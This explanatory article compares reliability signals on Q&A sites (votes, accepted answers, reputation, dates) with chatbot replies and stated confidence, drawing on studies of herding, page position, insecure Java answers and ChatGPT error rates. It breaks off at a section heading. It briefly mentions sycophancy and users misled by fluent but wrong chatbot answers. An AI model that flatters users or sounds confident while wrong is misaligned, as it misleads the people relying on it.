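# Votes, dates and competing answers as signs of reliability, compared with the stated confidence of language models

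## Judging an answer without being able to check it

People who look up an answer often cannot check it. They may lack the knowledge, time or equipment, so they judge it by who wrote it and when, how many others approved of it, and whether anyone disagreed. A *reliability signal* is anything visible with an answer, other than proof, that a reader takes as evidence of whether the answer is right. Question-and-answer websites show several such signals next to every answer. Chatbots built on language models now answer many of the same questions but show few of these signals, although a user can ask the model how sure it is.

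The standard example of such a website is Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008 for programmers to help each other and grew into Stack Exchange, a network of sites on subjects from mathematics to cooking. By 2025 Stack Overflow alone held more than 24 million questions, 36 million answers and 91 million comments, according to *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025). For *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model sort 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to about 7% three years later. Han and colleagues think people now take simple problems to chatbots. If so, many of the people who now get answers without votes, dates or competing answers beside them are beginners, who are the least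 able to check what they get.

### The same question on a web page and in a chat window

A programmer who wants to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the remaining items in order might search online and find a Stack Overflow page. The question is at the top, with answers from several people below it. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) describes this layout, which is much the same across the Stack Exchange network.

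Each answer has a *score* beside it, the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. Answers with higher scores appear nearer the top, and ties appear in random order. The subtraction loses some information, since twelve upvotes and no downvotes give the same score as sixty upvotes and forty-eight downvotes. Voters are also a small fraction of readers. Only registered users can vote, and Matthews (2015) notes in *Use of credibility heuristics in a social question-answering service* that a popular page can draw half a million views over five years but twenty or fewer contributions from members.

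Votes also count towards the author's *reputation*, a running total of points shown by the author's name. Joel Spolsky, who co-founded Stack Overflow, recalled the original rules in Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018). An upvote earned the author ten points and a downvote cost the author two. Whoever cast the downvote also lost one point, so that nobody would do it idly. The total follows the person across topics, so someone who earned 50,000 points on database questions has the same total shown when they answer a question about lists.

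The asker can mark one answer as the most helpful. This *accepted answer* gets a green tick and, on most sites in the network but not on Stack Overflow, is pinned to the top of the page. According to the community's guide on Meta Stack Exchange, askers should choose the answer that solved their problem or dealt with it most thoroughly. Acceptance is the verdict of one person who did not know the answer beforehand, but that person had the actual problem and could try the solution on it, which most voters could not.

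Dates can help a reader work out why two answers differ. For removing duplicates from a list, an answer from 2009 might use a loop that records the items it has already seen. A later answer might use a single line that relies on Python dictionaries keeping their items in order, which the language has guaranteed only since version 3.7 came out in 2018. Comments also help because, unlike downvotes, they can give reasons for an objection. A comment under either answer may point out, for example, that the method fails when the items are themselves lists.

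Competing answers are less common than the famous pages suggest. In the 250 communities that Burghardt and colleagues studied, questions received almost three answers on average, but roughly half gave readers nothing to compare, because 42% received exactly one answer and about 10% received none.

A chatbot, given the same question, returns a few fluent sentences and a piece of code, most likely the one-line version, perhaps with the warning about lists. This answer may well be better than most of those on the web page, but it has no score, tick, author or rival, and often no source that the reader could open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot replies from conversations up to October 2025. Each reply made a checkable claim or recommendation, and the user then responded to it. In 31.9% of them the wording appealed to research, experts or some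 other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Some links that users saw on screen may be missing from the records, so the true gap could be smaller. Biswas and Lin illustrate the gap with a reply that begins "According to the agency's official notice" and gives a deadline. The opening reads like a citation, but the reply doesn't show the notice, so the reader can't inspect it.

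### Why the chatbot's answer arrives bare

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model further, partly on people's judgements of which replies are better, to make the likely continuations useful. Some of the original training text came from the pages described above. Han and colleagues point out that LLaMA, an early Meta model, and models trained on The Pile, a public text collection, drew on Stack Exchange, and that OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024.

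Votes may have influenced the training text, but the model's answer has none of its own, because people vote on text that already exists and this text was just generated for a single reader. The chat may show the time of the reply, but that is only when the software produced the words. The knowledge behind them comes from documents written in many different years, and the model blends these without keeping a date for each claim. Running the model again can produce a different answer to compare with the first, but the chat window normally shows only one run.

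The probabilities inside this process are also easy to misread. They apply to the next token, and a model can assign a probability near 100% to its next word in the middle of a false sentence. A user can instead ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. This *stated confidence* is useful as a probability only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

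### How far a signal should move a reader

A signal is informative if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(signal, if the answer is right) ÷ P(signal, if the answer is wrong)

The reader starts with some probability that the answer is right (the prior), expresses it as odds, and multiplies:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

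Suppose that 70% of the answers on some topic are right, and that a signal, say a score above ten, appears on 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. The odds before are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. Doubled, they are about 4.67, which is a probability of 0.82. The same sum is easier to see with a hundred answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
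| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal present | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Signal absent | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| All answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 68 answers with the signal, 56 are right, so a reader who follows all of them will be wrong slightly more than one time in six.

In the bottom half of the table, only 14 of the 32 answers without the signal are right (44%), so here a missing signal should change the reader's estimate more than a present one. But this holds only where the signal could have appeared. No chatbot reply has a score, whether it is right or wrong, so the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the reader's estimate at 70%. The reader then has only the prior to go on, which depends on how often this model gets this kind of question right, and few readers know that.

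A common signal can therefore be useless. If 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers have it, the ratio is again 1.

With two signals, a reader can multiply the odds by both ratios if the signals are independent given the truth, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Two independent signals with a ratio of 2 each would raise the 70% to 90%. If the second merely copies the first, the probability stays at 82%. Herding, the habit of rating something higher or lower because of earlier ratings, weakens this independence, so a hundred votes may reflect far fewer than a hundred separate opinions.

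### What a signal is worth and what readers make of it

Readers may give a signal more or less weight than its likelihood ratio justifies. The psychologist Egon Brunswik distinguished a cue's actual strength from the weight it receives in his "lens model" of judgement, in which a judge infers something unseen from imperfect cues. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of AI-simulated survey respondents, restates his terms: a cue's validity is how strongly it relates to the thing being judged, and its utilisation is the weight the judge gives it. For answers, *signal validity* is how strongly a signal is associated with correctness, and *signal use* is how strongly readers let it change their judgement.

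*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scheme to people judging AI systems and splits each side in two. Relevant cues must exist and be available, and the person must notice them and then use them properly. The judgment can fail at any of these points. The chatbot's missing score is a failure of availability, which the reader can't fix by being more careful.

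Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, distinguish cues by their origin. Intrinsic cues come from the model or its development, such as its output or measured performance. Extrinsic cues come from social and organisational processes outside it. By this division, a model's stated confidence is intrinsic and a community's votes are extrinsic. A reader who asks a chatbot how sure it is gets a second statement from the same source, so it is clearly doubtful that the two statements meet the independence condition above.

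People's use of a signal can show in their trust, which is an attitude, or in their reliance, which is an act. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress this distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. High accuracy can hide a lack of appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will do well without showing any ability to spot the other 5%.

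People can even rely more on a source they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants more but avoided asking them for fear of looking stupid, and relied instead on AI tools they described as unreliable. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. Eight people's accounts of their own habits cannot establish how common this is, but they are enough to show that a questionnaire about trust may be a poor guide to what people do with an answer.

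### Shortcuts

Research on the credibility of websites began well before chatbots and has mostly studied signal use. It treats credibility as a perception, something the reader arrives at, and asks what produces it. After focus groups with 109 participants, Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, identified six rules of thumb, which Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, later summarised. Three fit a Stack Overflow page closely:

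- *Endorsement*: people believe what others believe, whether the others are friends or an anonymous total. The score invites this.
- *Reputation*: people prefer a source whose name they recognise. The author's points offer a substitute for recognition.
- *Consistency*: people accept a claim once another independent source agrees with it. Rival answers make the comparison possible.

The remaining rules are to believe what confirms one's existing view and to distrust a site that violates expectations (through typing errors, for instance) or seems to be selling something. People can apply these rules without a community, so they still use them in a chat window. The same is true of the rule that length implies strength, an example given in *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008). A chatbot's reply is usually long enough, free of typing errors and polite about the user's assumptions. Metzger and Flanagin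 cite signalling theory, which holds that signals are most reliable when faking them is difficult or takes a lot of resources. Clean, confident prose used to take a writer some effort. A language model produces it as easily when the content is wrong as when it is right, so it is presumably a less valid sign of reliability than it was, though people still use it out of habit.

Sundar's model, named after four features of digital media (modality, agency, interactivity and navigability), describes how such habits work. A feature of the interface supplies a cue, the cue triggers a rule already stored in memory, and the rule shapes the person's judgement of quality and credibility. This happens only if the person notices the cue and the rule comes readily to mind and suits the situation. People are often unaware of this process and report only that the message seemed credible.

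These shortcuts are still sensible when the signal a reader follows is valid. Metzger and Flanagin point to evidence that rules of thumb can work as well as laborious analysis.

Matthews tested the use of such cues on Stack Exchange material. Fifty-three students of computing, information science and philosophy gave 855 ratings of how convincing they found answers to questions related to their courses. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the test page showed the score, the author's reputation and the accepted mark, and in the rest it hid them. Matthews then measured how well the students' ratings agreed with the community's score, using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that is 0 for no association and 1 for perfect agreement. Overall it was 0.137 with the cues hidden and 0.284 with them shown. The students' own familiarity with the topic made a large difference:

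| Prior knowledge of the topic | Cues hidden | Cues shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.087 | 0.280 |
| Medium | 0.198 | 0.310 |
| High | 0.248 | 0.300 |

When they had only the text to judge by, students who knew little about the subject agreed with the community barely more than chance. When they could also see the cues, they agreed with it almost as much as the students who knew the subject, and they became more confident in their ratings. Yet only three of the 532 usable comments explaining the ratings mentioned the score or the author's reputation. Either the students did not notice that the cues had influenced them, as Sundar's account would predict, or they did not want to admit it.

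The cues appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the tick. More importantly, it compared students' judgments with the community's score and not with a checked answer, so it measures only how students used the cues. The left-hand column offers weak evidence that the score is valid, since students who knew more agreed more with a score they could not see. This could happen because votes track quality, but also because informed people share the same tastes. Matthews calls the cues double-edged because they are often a useful guide but can also draw attention away from a better answer lower down. Students with little knowledge moved furthest towards the score and became more confident as they did, so the accuracy of their final judgments depended on whether the voters had been right.

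## Votes, accepted answers and author reputation

Votes can help a reader find a correct answer only if the voters accurately judged correctness, or something close to it.

### What a vote records

The upvote arrow on Stack Overflow is labeled "This answer is useful", and *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) describes the score as the community's view of an answer's usefulness and quality. An answer can be useful without being correct, for example if it makes an error message go away temporarily. Some correct answers are useless to nearly everyone who finds them, because they cover a rare case or assume too much knowledge. People also upvote answers they find well written, and on a question such as which programming language to learn first, an upvote mostly means that the voter agrees.

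The score depends on traffic too. An answer that 100,000 people read has more chances to collect votes than an equally good one that 500 people read. Readers may be just as satisfied with an answer that scores 4 on an obscure question as with one that scores 200 on a beginner's question. Scores are easier to compare between answers on the same page, though the older answer has had longer to collect votes.

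The tick means only that the asker received "an answer that worked for him or her personally", in the words of Stack Overflow's guidance, quoted in *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019). According to the same guidance, some askers never come back to accept an answer, and others leave the tick where it is after a better answer arrives. Burghardt and colleagues found that askers in technical communities accepted an answer 59% of the time, so pages without a tick are common. They also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and its acceptance, where 0 would mean no association. This suggests that voters and askers often prefer different answers, although differences in traffic between questions would also lower the correlation.

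An author's reputation adds up these same judgements, so it inherits whatever is wrong with them.

### When many voters beat one

Individual voters make mistakes, but a group can still be reliable if the mistakes cancel out. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this, now called the *jury theorem*. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters and approaches 1.

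With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is correct if all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). Together that is about 65%, slightly better than one voter alone. For any odd number of voters n, the sum runs over every possible majority:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for all k greater than n/2

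Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

| Number of voters | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If voters are wrong more often than right, as in the last column, adding more of them makes the majority worse.

Voting on Stack Exchange fits the theorem only loosely, since nobody has to vote and there may be several answers to choose from. But the theorem shows how much a majority's accuracy depends on voters judging independently. Suppose that 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, but that on 30% of questions they all copy one person. On those questions the majority is right only as often as that person, so its overall accuracy falls from 98% to about 87% (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.6). Adding more voters could not raise it above 88%.

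Copying does more damage if it is spread across every question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a model in which each voter has some probability of copying an "opinion leader". If that probability is 30% and everyone's own judgement is still right 60% of the time, each of the other 100 voters is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 when the leader is right, and the majority is almost certain to be right. When the leader is wrong, each is right with probability only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the majority is right only about 4% of the time. Overall, the majority of the 101 voters is right about 62% of the time, compared with 60% for the leader alone. At this level of skill, a large crowd adds almost nothing once each voter's chance of copying the leader exceeds one in six.

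Voters can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's votes. If the official documentation contains an error, everyone who relies on it will probably get the answer wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and notes that a secret ballot does not remove them.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a replacement theorem with a more modest conclusion, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The theorem assumes that people are more likely to be right than wrong on most questions but not all, because the evidence sometimes misleads nearly everyone. If the evidence misleads on 20% of questions and helps on the rest, even an enormous crowd will be right only 80% of the time. On the misleading questions, extra votes push the majority further towards the wrong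 answer, as in the last column of the table. A reader who sees only the score can't tell these questions from the others.

### Early votes and later ones

An item with many early upvotes usually goes on to receive more. This could be herding, or the item could be good. To separate the two, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, where users rate each other's comments. For five months, they randomly gave some newly posted comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments.

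A comment given a fake upvote was 32% more likely to be rated positively by its next viewer than a comment without a fake vote. This is a relative increase, so a 10% chance would become 13.2%. The effect accumulated, and final ratings ended up 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect. Some people followed them, but others responded by voting the comment up. Taylor's summary of the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the two reactions cancelled out. At least on that site, a high score is therefore more likely to be inflated than a low score is to be unfairly low. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who has run similar experiments, asked in MIT News whether the difference came from the site's generally positive mood.

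Muchnik and colleagues found that the fake votes worked both by attracting more voters and by changing people's opinions. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed upward herding, while those on economics, IT, general news and "fun" did not. IT is the closest of these topics to Stack Overflow. People may copy others' votes less when they can test a claim or already know the answer, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

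*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) notes that the site in the 2013 experiment ordered comments by time alone, so an extra vote could not move a comment up the page. This is another difference from Stack Exchange, where an early vote makes an answer look popular and may also lift it above competing answers.

In a 2006 study, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let separate groups of people listen to the same unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Each group saw only its own download counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) discusses later models of the same data, which suggest that a song's place in the list may have mattered much more than first thought.

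Vote scores can differ widely from what people prefer when they judge alone. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, describe a game in which players chose between 400 pairs of images without seeing votes or rankings. The images' Reddit scores predicted the players' choices poorly. Taste in images has no correct answer, so this is evidence about how popularity relates to independent preference, not about accuracy.

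### Position on the page

Burghardt and colleagues analysed 23 million votes cast in 250 Stack Exchange communities between 2009 and September 2014. For each vote, they reconstructed the page as it stood just before and used a dozen features of the answers to predict which one the voter would choose. The best predictors were an answer's place on the page and its *word share*, its fraction of all the words in the competing answers. Word count had a slightly negative association with votes, so standing out seems to have mattered more than length itself. The author's reputation, the number of links and the ease of reading made little difference.

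Acceptance also attracted votes. Answers that were later accepted were already doing well beforehand, and they did even better afterwards, especially on pages with many answers. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* cites a similar finding by Gantayat and colleagues in 2015 that, after an answer was accepted, the community voted for it over rivals whose earlier scores were as high or higher. Acceptance and score are therefore not independent, and a reader who sees an accepted answer with 50 upvotes can't know how many of them resulted from its acceptance.

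Records of past votes cannot establish that voters are lazy. Answers are near the top because earlier voters liked them, and if those voters chose well, a careful person who read every answer would also tend to choose the top one. Quality affects both an answer's position and the next vote, and the records contain no separate measure of quality that a researcher could hold constant. An answer with a high word share might be the only thorough one on the page. The voters may differ too, since people who arrive after an answer has been accepted, or when there are already ten answers, could be less patient than those who came first. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot completely separate the effect of shortcuts from that of quality, and they call for experiments.

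Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid people to choose "the most correct answer" to each of ten questions from the English Language Learners site. Each question came with two or eight real answers in random order. The page also showed 228 of the participants invented scores, with the highest at the top. These participants chose from the top half of the list 58% of the time when there were two answers and 68% of the time when there were eight. Because the order was random, quality could not explain the preference. The 270 participants who saw no scores also favored the top answers when there were eight, but they chose the lower answer more often when there were two, which the researchers could not explain.

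The size of the invented score made no detectable difference after adjusting for position. A score may work mainly by leading people to trust the top of the list, but the highest score always came first, so the design could not fully separate the effect of the score from the effect of position.

A change in Stack Exchange's software provided a check under real conditions. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores oldest first, and after that it listed them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman compared votes on tied pairs before and after the change and found that the older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first. With 15 answers on the page, its chance of getting the vote was about 0.45 when it always came first and 0.35 when the order was random.

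Dev and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the link between early and later votes on Stack Exchange is influence. They used *instrumental variables*, a method from economics that relies on finding something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Their instruments were how soon an answer arrived and its place in the order of posting, since quick answers collect more early votes. They compared the results with ordinary regression, which treats the whole association as an effect. The coefficients below are for the first 5% of votes, and a larger number means a stronger effect on later votes.

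| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variables | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrumental variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User (computing) | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

By these estimates, early votes do cause later ones, but only about half as strongly as the raw association suggests. The rest of the association presumably comes from whatever makes an answer appeal to both early and late voters, including its quality. The method works only if timing has no other connection with later votes, which is doubtful because experienced users tend to answer first. The results also fit poorly with the 2013 news-site experiment, which found no herding on IT topics, whereas the computing site here had the largest coefficient for early votes.

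An author's standing also affects votes. Dev and colleagues estimated this effect using the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered, reasoning that someone who happens to answer much-visited questions will collect more honours without writing better answers. Gold badges, the rarest award shown beside an author's name, raised an answer's score two to three times as much as silver or bronze badges, and had more influence than reputation points. If that is right, reputation is partly circular, because past votes earn the badge, the badge attracts votes, and those votes raise the author's reputation.

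### Checking the signals against secure and insecure code

None of these experiments shows whether the answers that win votes are correct. Testing that requires a method that doesn't involve votes. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) used one in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, which examined Java code that handles encryption, passwords and secure connections. They collected 25,855 pieces of code that appeared to use security libraries, kept the 8,690 that appeared in similar form at least twice, and read those by hand. They used published criteria to label code as insecure if, for example, it accepted any website's security certificate without checking it, or used an encryption key written directly into the program. After discarding irrelevant code, they had 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

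| | Secure answers (785) | Insecure answers (644) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 5 | 14 |
| Accepted by the asker | 297 (38%) | 239 (37%) |
| Author's mean reputation | 18,654 | 14,678 |

Insecure answers had a higher mean score than secure ones, but Fischer, Wang and colleagues found no sign of a difference (p = 0.97) when they compared the two groups with a test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values. A few insecure answers with very high scores probably account for the higher mean. The researchers' warning that users cannot rely on votes to identify secure answers is justified, but these results do not show that a high score is evidence of insecurity.

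Acceptance was just as uninformative. Of the 536 accepted answers, 45% were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. The likelihood ratio for the acceptance tick is 38% divided by 37%, or about 1.02, so the tick should hardly change a reader's estimate of whether an answer is secure.

Reputation was a weak signal, though better than either the score or the tick in this sample. People who wrote secure answers had only a slightly higher reputation on average. If one picked a secure and an insecure answer at random, the secure one's author would have the higher reputation in about 53 or 54 cases out of 100. Users with at least 20,000 points, whom the site calls "trusted users", wrote 208 of the answers, of which 71 (34%) were insecure. The paper's introduction instead gives 26 out of 72 (36%), without explaining the difference. Following only trusted users would have reduced the share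 of insecure answers a reader saw from 45% to about 34%, although Fischer, Wang and colleagues conclude that the reputation mechanism fails for security questions. Using the larger counts, trusted users wrote 17.5% of the secure answers and 11% of the insecure ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

One reason is that points earned on other subjects count in full. Fischer, Wang and colleagues found an Android expert with 17,700 points, in the top 2% of all users, who had posted nine pieces of insecure code, apparently without knowing they were insecure.

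The sample covers one programming language and only code that people had posted more than once, and these answers had more views than the ones left out. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of how much of Stack Overflow is wrong. These limits affect the comparison between secure and insecure answers less, though the pattern of votes might be different for code that appears only once.

### Were the voters judging something else?

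Most of the voters had a program that didn't work, and they could see at once whether an answer fixed it. They weren't asked whether the code was secure, and running it wouldn't have told them, because a program that accepts every certificate works normally until somebody attacks it. On this view, the Java study shows that votes don't measure security, which they were never meant to do.

The study itself offers some support for this. The largest group of insecure answers was 32 copies of code that switched off certificate checks. Askers had wanted to set up secure connections or get rid of connection errors. The code removed the errors, and 13 of the 32 copies (41%) got the tick. The largest secure group was 65 copies of code for connecting Android apps to Facebook. Most were relevant but did not solve the asker's particular problem, and only 18 (28%) got the tick. These are only two groups,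 but in both, acceptance seems to have depended on whether the code worked for the asker, which is what the tick is supposed to record. In some other cases, experts had not yet shown the insecure method to be broken when the author posted it, so voters could hardly have known that it was insecure.

The objection defends the voters well but doesn't help the reader much, because someone who copies code into a banking app needs it to be secure, whatever the voters had in mind. Code that disables certificate checking is also harder to excuse than code that uses an algorithm experts broke later, because it was insecure from the day its author posted it. Only one of the 32 answers contained a warning, six others had at least one comment about the danger, and the remaining 25 had neither.

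Many of those readers copied the code. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from Stack Overflow. They found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure piece. They labelled the code with a machine-learning classifier trained on hand-labelled examples, so some labels will be wrong, but they counted only clearly vulnerable code as insecure.

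The same problem should arise wherever a wrong answer can seem to work because its errors appear later or only in unusual cases. A formula may give the right result for the numbers the asker tried and fail for others. Fischer, Wang and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that 31% of the Stack Overflow posts they studied misused functions from Java's standard library. Such mistakes are not necessarily security flaws, and a quick trial can easily miss them.

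Few studies have directly tested the natural expectation that votes are more reliable for properties that voters can see. The closest is *How Do Java Developers Reuse StackOverflow Answers in Their GitHub Projects?* (2023), which compares answers that developers had copied into software projects with rival answers they had not copied, in 130 discussion threads. The copied answers usually had higher scores, longer code and longer explanations, and the paper takes the higher scores as a sign of better quality. This is some evidence that votes track practical usefulness. But the developers could see the scores when they chose, and the high-scoring answers were at the top of the page, so the same pattern would appear if they had simply taken the first answer. Reuse also doesn't establish that an answer is correct, as the Android apps show.

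The Mechanical Turk experiment gives better evidence that voters respond to the content of answers. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman averaged over the random positions and found that much the same answers were popular whether people saw two answers or eight. The rank correlation was 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them. Since position had been averaged out, something in the text must have attracted these votes. This does not show that the popular answers were correct, because people can agree on a mistake. But the questions were about everyday English and most participants were American, Canadian or British, so it is reasonable to think their agreement came largely from shared knowledge. The hidden scores in Matthews's experiment gave weak evidence of the same kind.

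So a high score probably raises the chance that an answer works in ordinary use, though no study here gives a likelihood ratio for this. For security, where researchers did check the answers, the ratio looks close to 1.

### Estimating reliability from an author's record

If raw votes and reputation points are such rough measures, a better statistic might extract more from the same records. Tabibian, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Distilling Information Reliability and Source Trustworthiness from Digital Traces*, tried to do this with the time that an answer takes to win acceptance. They reasoned that a trustworthy author's answers should win it sooner, but that the wait also depends on the question. Their model for Stack Overflow therefore gives each answer an acceptance rate with two parts:

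acceptance rate = β (the question's contribution) + α (the author's contribution)

An answer with a higher rate should be accepted sooner. The model assigns a high α to authors whose answers are accepted quickly even on questions where others have to wait. Reputation, by contrast, rises by fifteen points for an accepted answer whether the question was easy or hard.

Tabibian and colleagues fitted the model to about 378,000 questions and 724,000 answers from the first half of 2011. Among the 140 users with more than 100 answers, the estimated probability that an answer would be accepted within four days, based on its author alone, ranged from 53% to 93%. The users with the highest estimates also had very high reputations, but the order differed. The model's first-place user was in the top 0.30% by Stack Overflow's own ranking, while its third-place user was in the top 0.01%.

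They then tested whether the model could pick the accepted answer from several competing ones, on questions it had not seen. It succeeded about 47% of the time, compared with 41% for choosing at random. Choosing the author with the most accepted answers did worse than the model. An author's history therefore contains some information about the next answer, but a gain of six percentage points is small for a model that uses hundreds of thousands of past answers. This is partly because the model has no estimate of β for a new question and does not use the answer's text.

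A perfect score on this test would only mean that the model could predict which answers askers accept. In the Java study, acceptance had almost no connection with security, so a model trained on accepted answers would learn to favour authors whose code runs, including those who switch off certificate checks. Better statistics can correct for the difficulty of questions and perhaps for an answer's position on the page. The model would need some answers checked by an expert to correct for problems that neither askers nor voters noticed.

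## Ratings of machine-written answers and of the models that write them

Votes don't build up on a chatbot's answer, because it usually has only one reader. Even if a hundred people ask the same question, the replies they get may differ in wording or substance, so a vote for one doesn't count for the others. Corrections don't accumulate either. A reader can point out a mistake, and the model may well write a better answer, but the next person to ask won't see the correction.

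Companies still collect many ratings of machine-written text. A thumbs-up under a reply rates only that reply. A preference leaderboard scores each model based on people's choices between its replies and another model's. Developers also use ratings to train models, which changes what those models later write for everyone.

### The thumbs-up button

Like the accepted-answer tick, a thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question. Later readers can see the tick beside the answer, whereas the thumbs-up goes to the company that runs the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because the user may have missed an error.

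*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), an early study of ChatGPT, measured how often that happens. The researchers put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model. They compared the replies, sentence by sentence, with the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials, and found at least one error in 52% of the replies. They did not grade the human answers in the same way, so the study gives no human error rate for comparison. The Java security study described above shows that accepted answers can be badly wrong too.

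Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's replies with human answers to the same questions. The participants had 20 minutes, did not know which answer was ChatGPT's, and could run code and search most of the web. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers as more correct, at an average of 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's. But they failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers. Seven participants said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them.

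The study is often remembered for finding that when participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, which they did in 35% of cases, that answer was wrong 77% of the time. However, ChatGPT had answered five of the eight test questions wrongly, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about twenty times, so the difference could be chance. The safer reading is that when participants chose ChatGPT's answer, they did not choose it for its correctness.

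The 39% also puts a rough limit on how strongly a thumbs-up can support an answer. If users click it whenever they believe an answer, and they recognise every right answer, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.5. That would raise a 70% chance of being right to about 86%. The true ratio is probably lower, because real users also doubt some right answers and few spend several minutes checking.

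### How newer models compare

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Kabir and colleagues tried its successor, GPT-4, on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. Today's leading models are several generations newer and routinely do programming work much harder than a typical Stack Overflow question, so the 52% is not a useful guide to how often they are wrong.

Other comparisons from the period have the same problem. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023) rated ChatGPT's answers below human ones on every aspect it considered. *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) is more recent but still tested GPT-3.5, along with a small version of Meta's LLaMA-2. It also used a different measure, which was how closely each reply resembled the accepted answer in wording and meaning.

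Similarity to a human answer is a poor measure of whether a machine-written answer is correct. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, 78% of ChatGPT's replies were inconsistent with the accepted human answer, but only 52% contained an error, so at least 26% differed from the accepted answer and were still correct. This is common in programming, where a problem often has several solutions.

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are presumably harder to find, since the obvious ones disappear first. The share of errors that readers miss could therefore stay high or rise while the number of errors falls.

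### From votes to a score for each model

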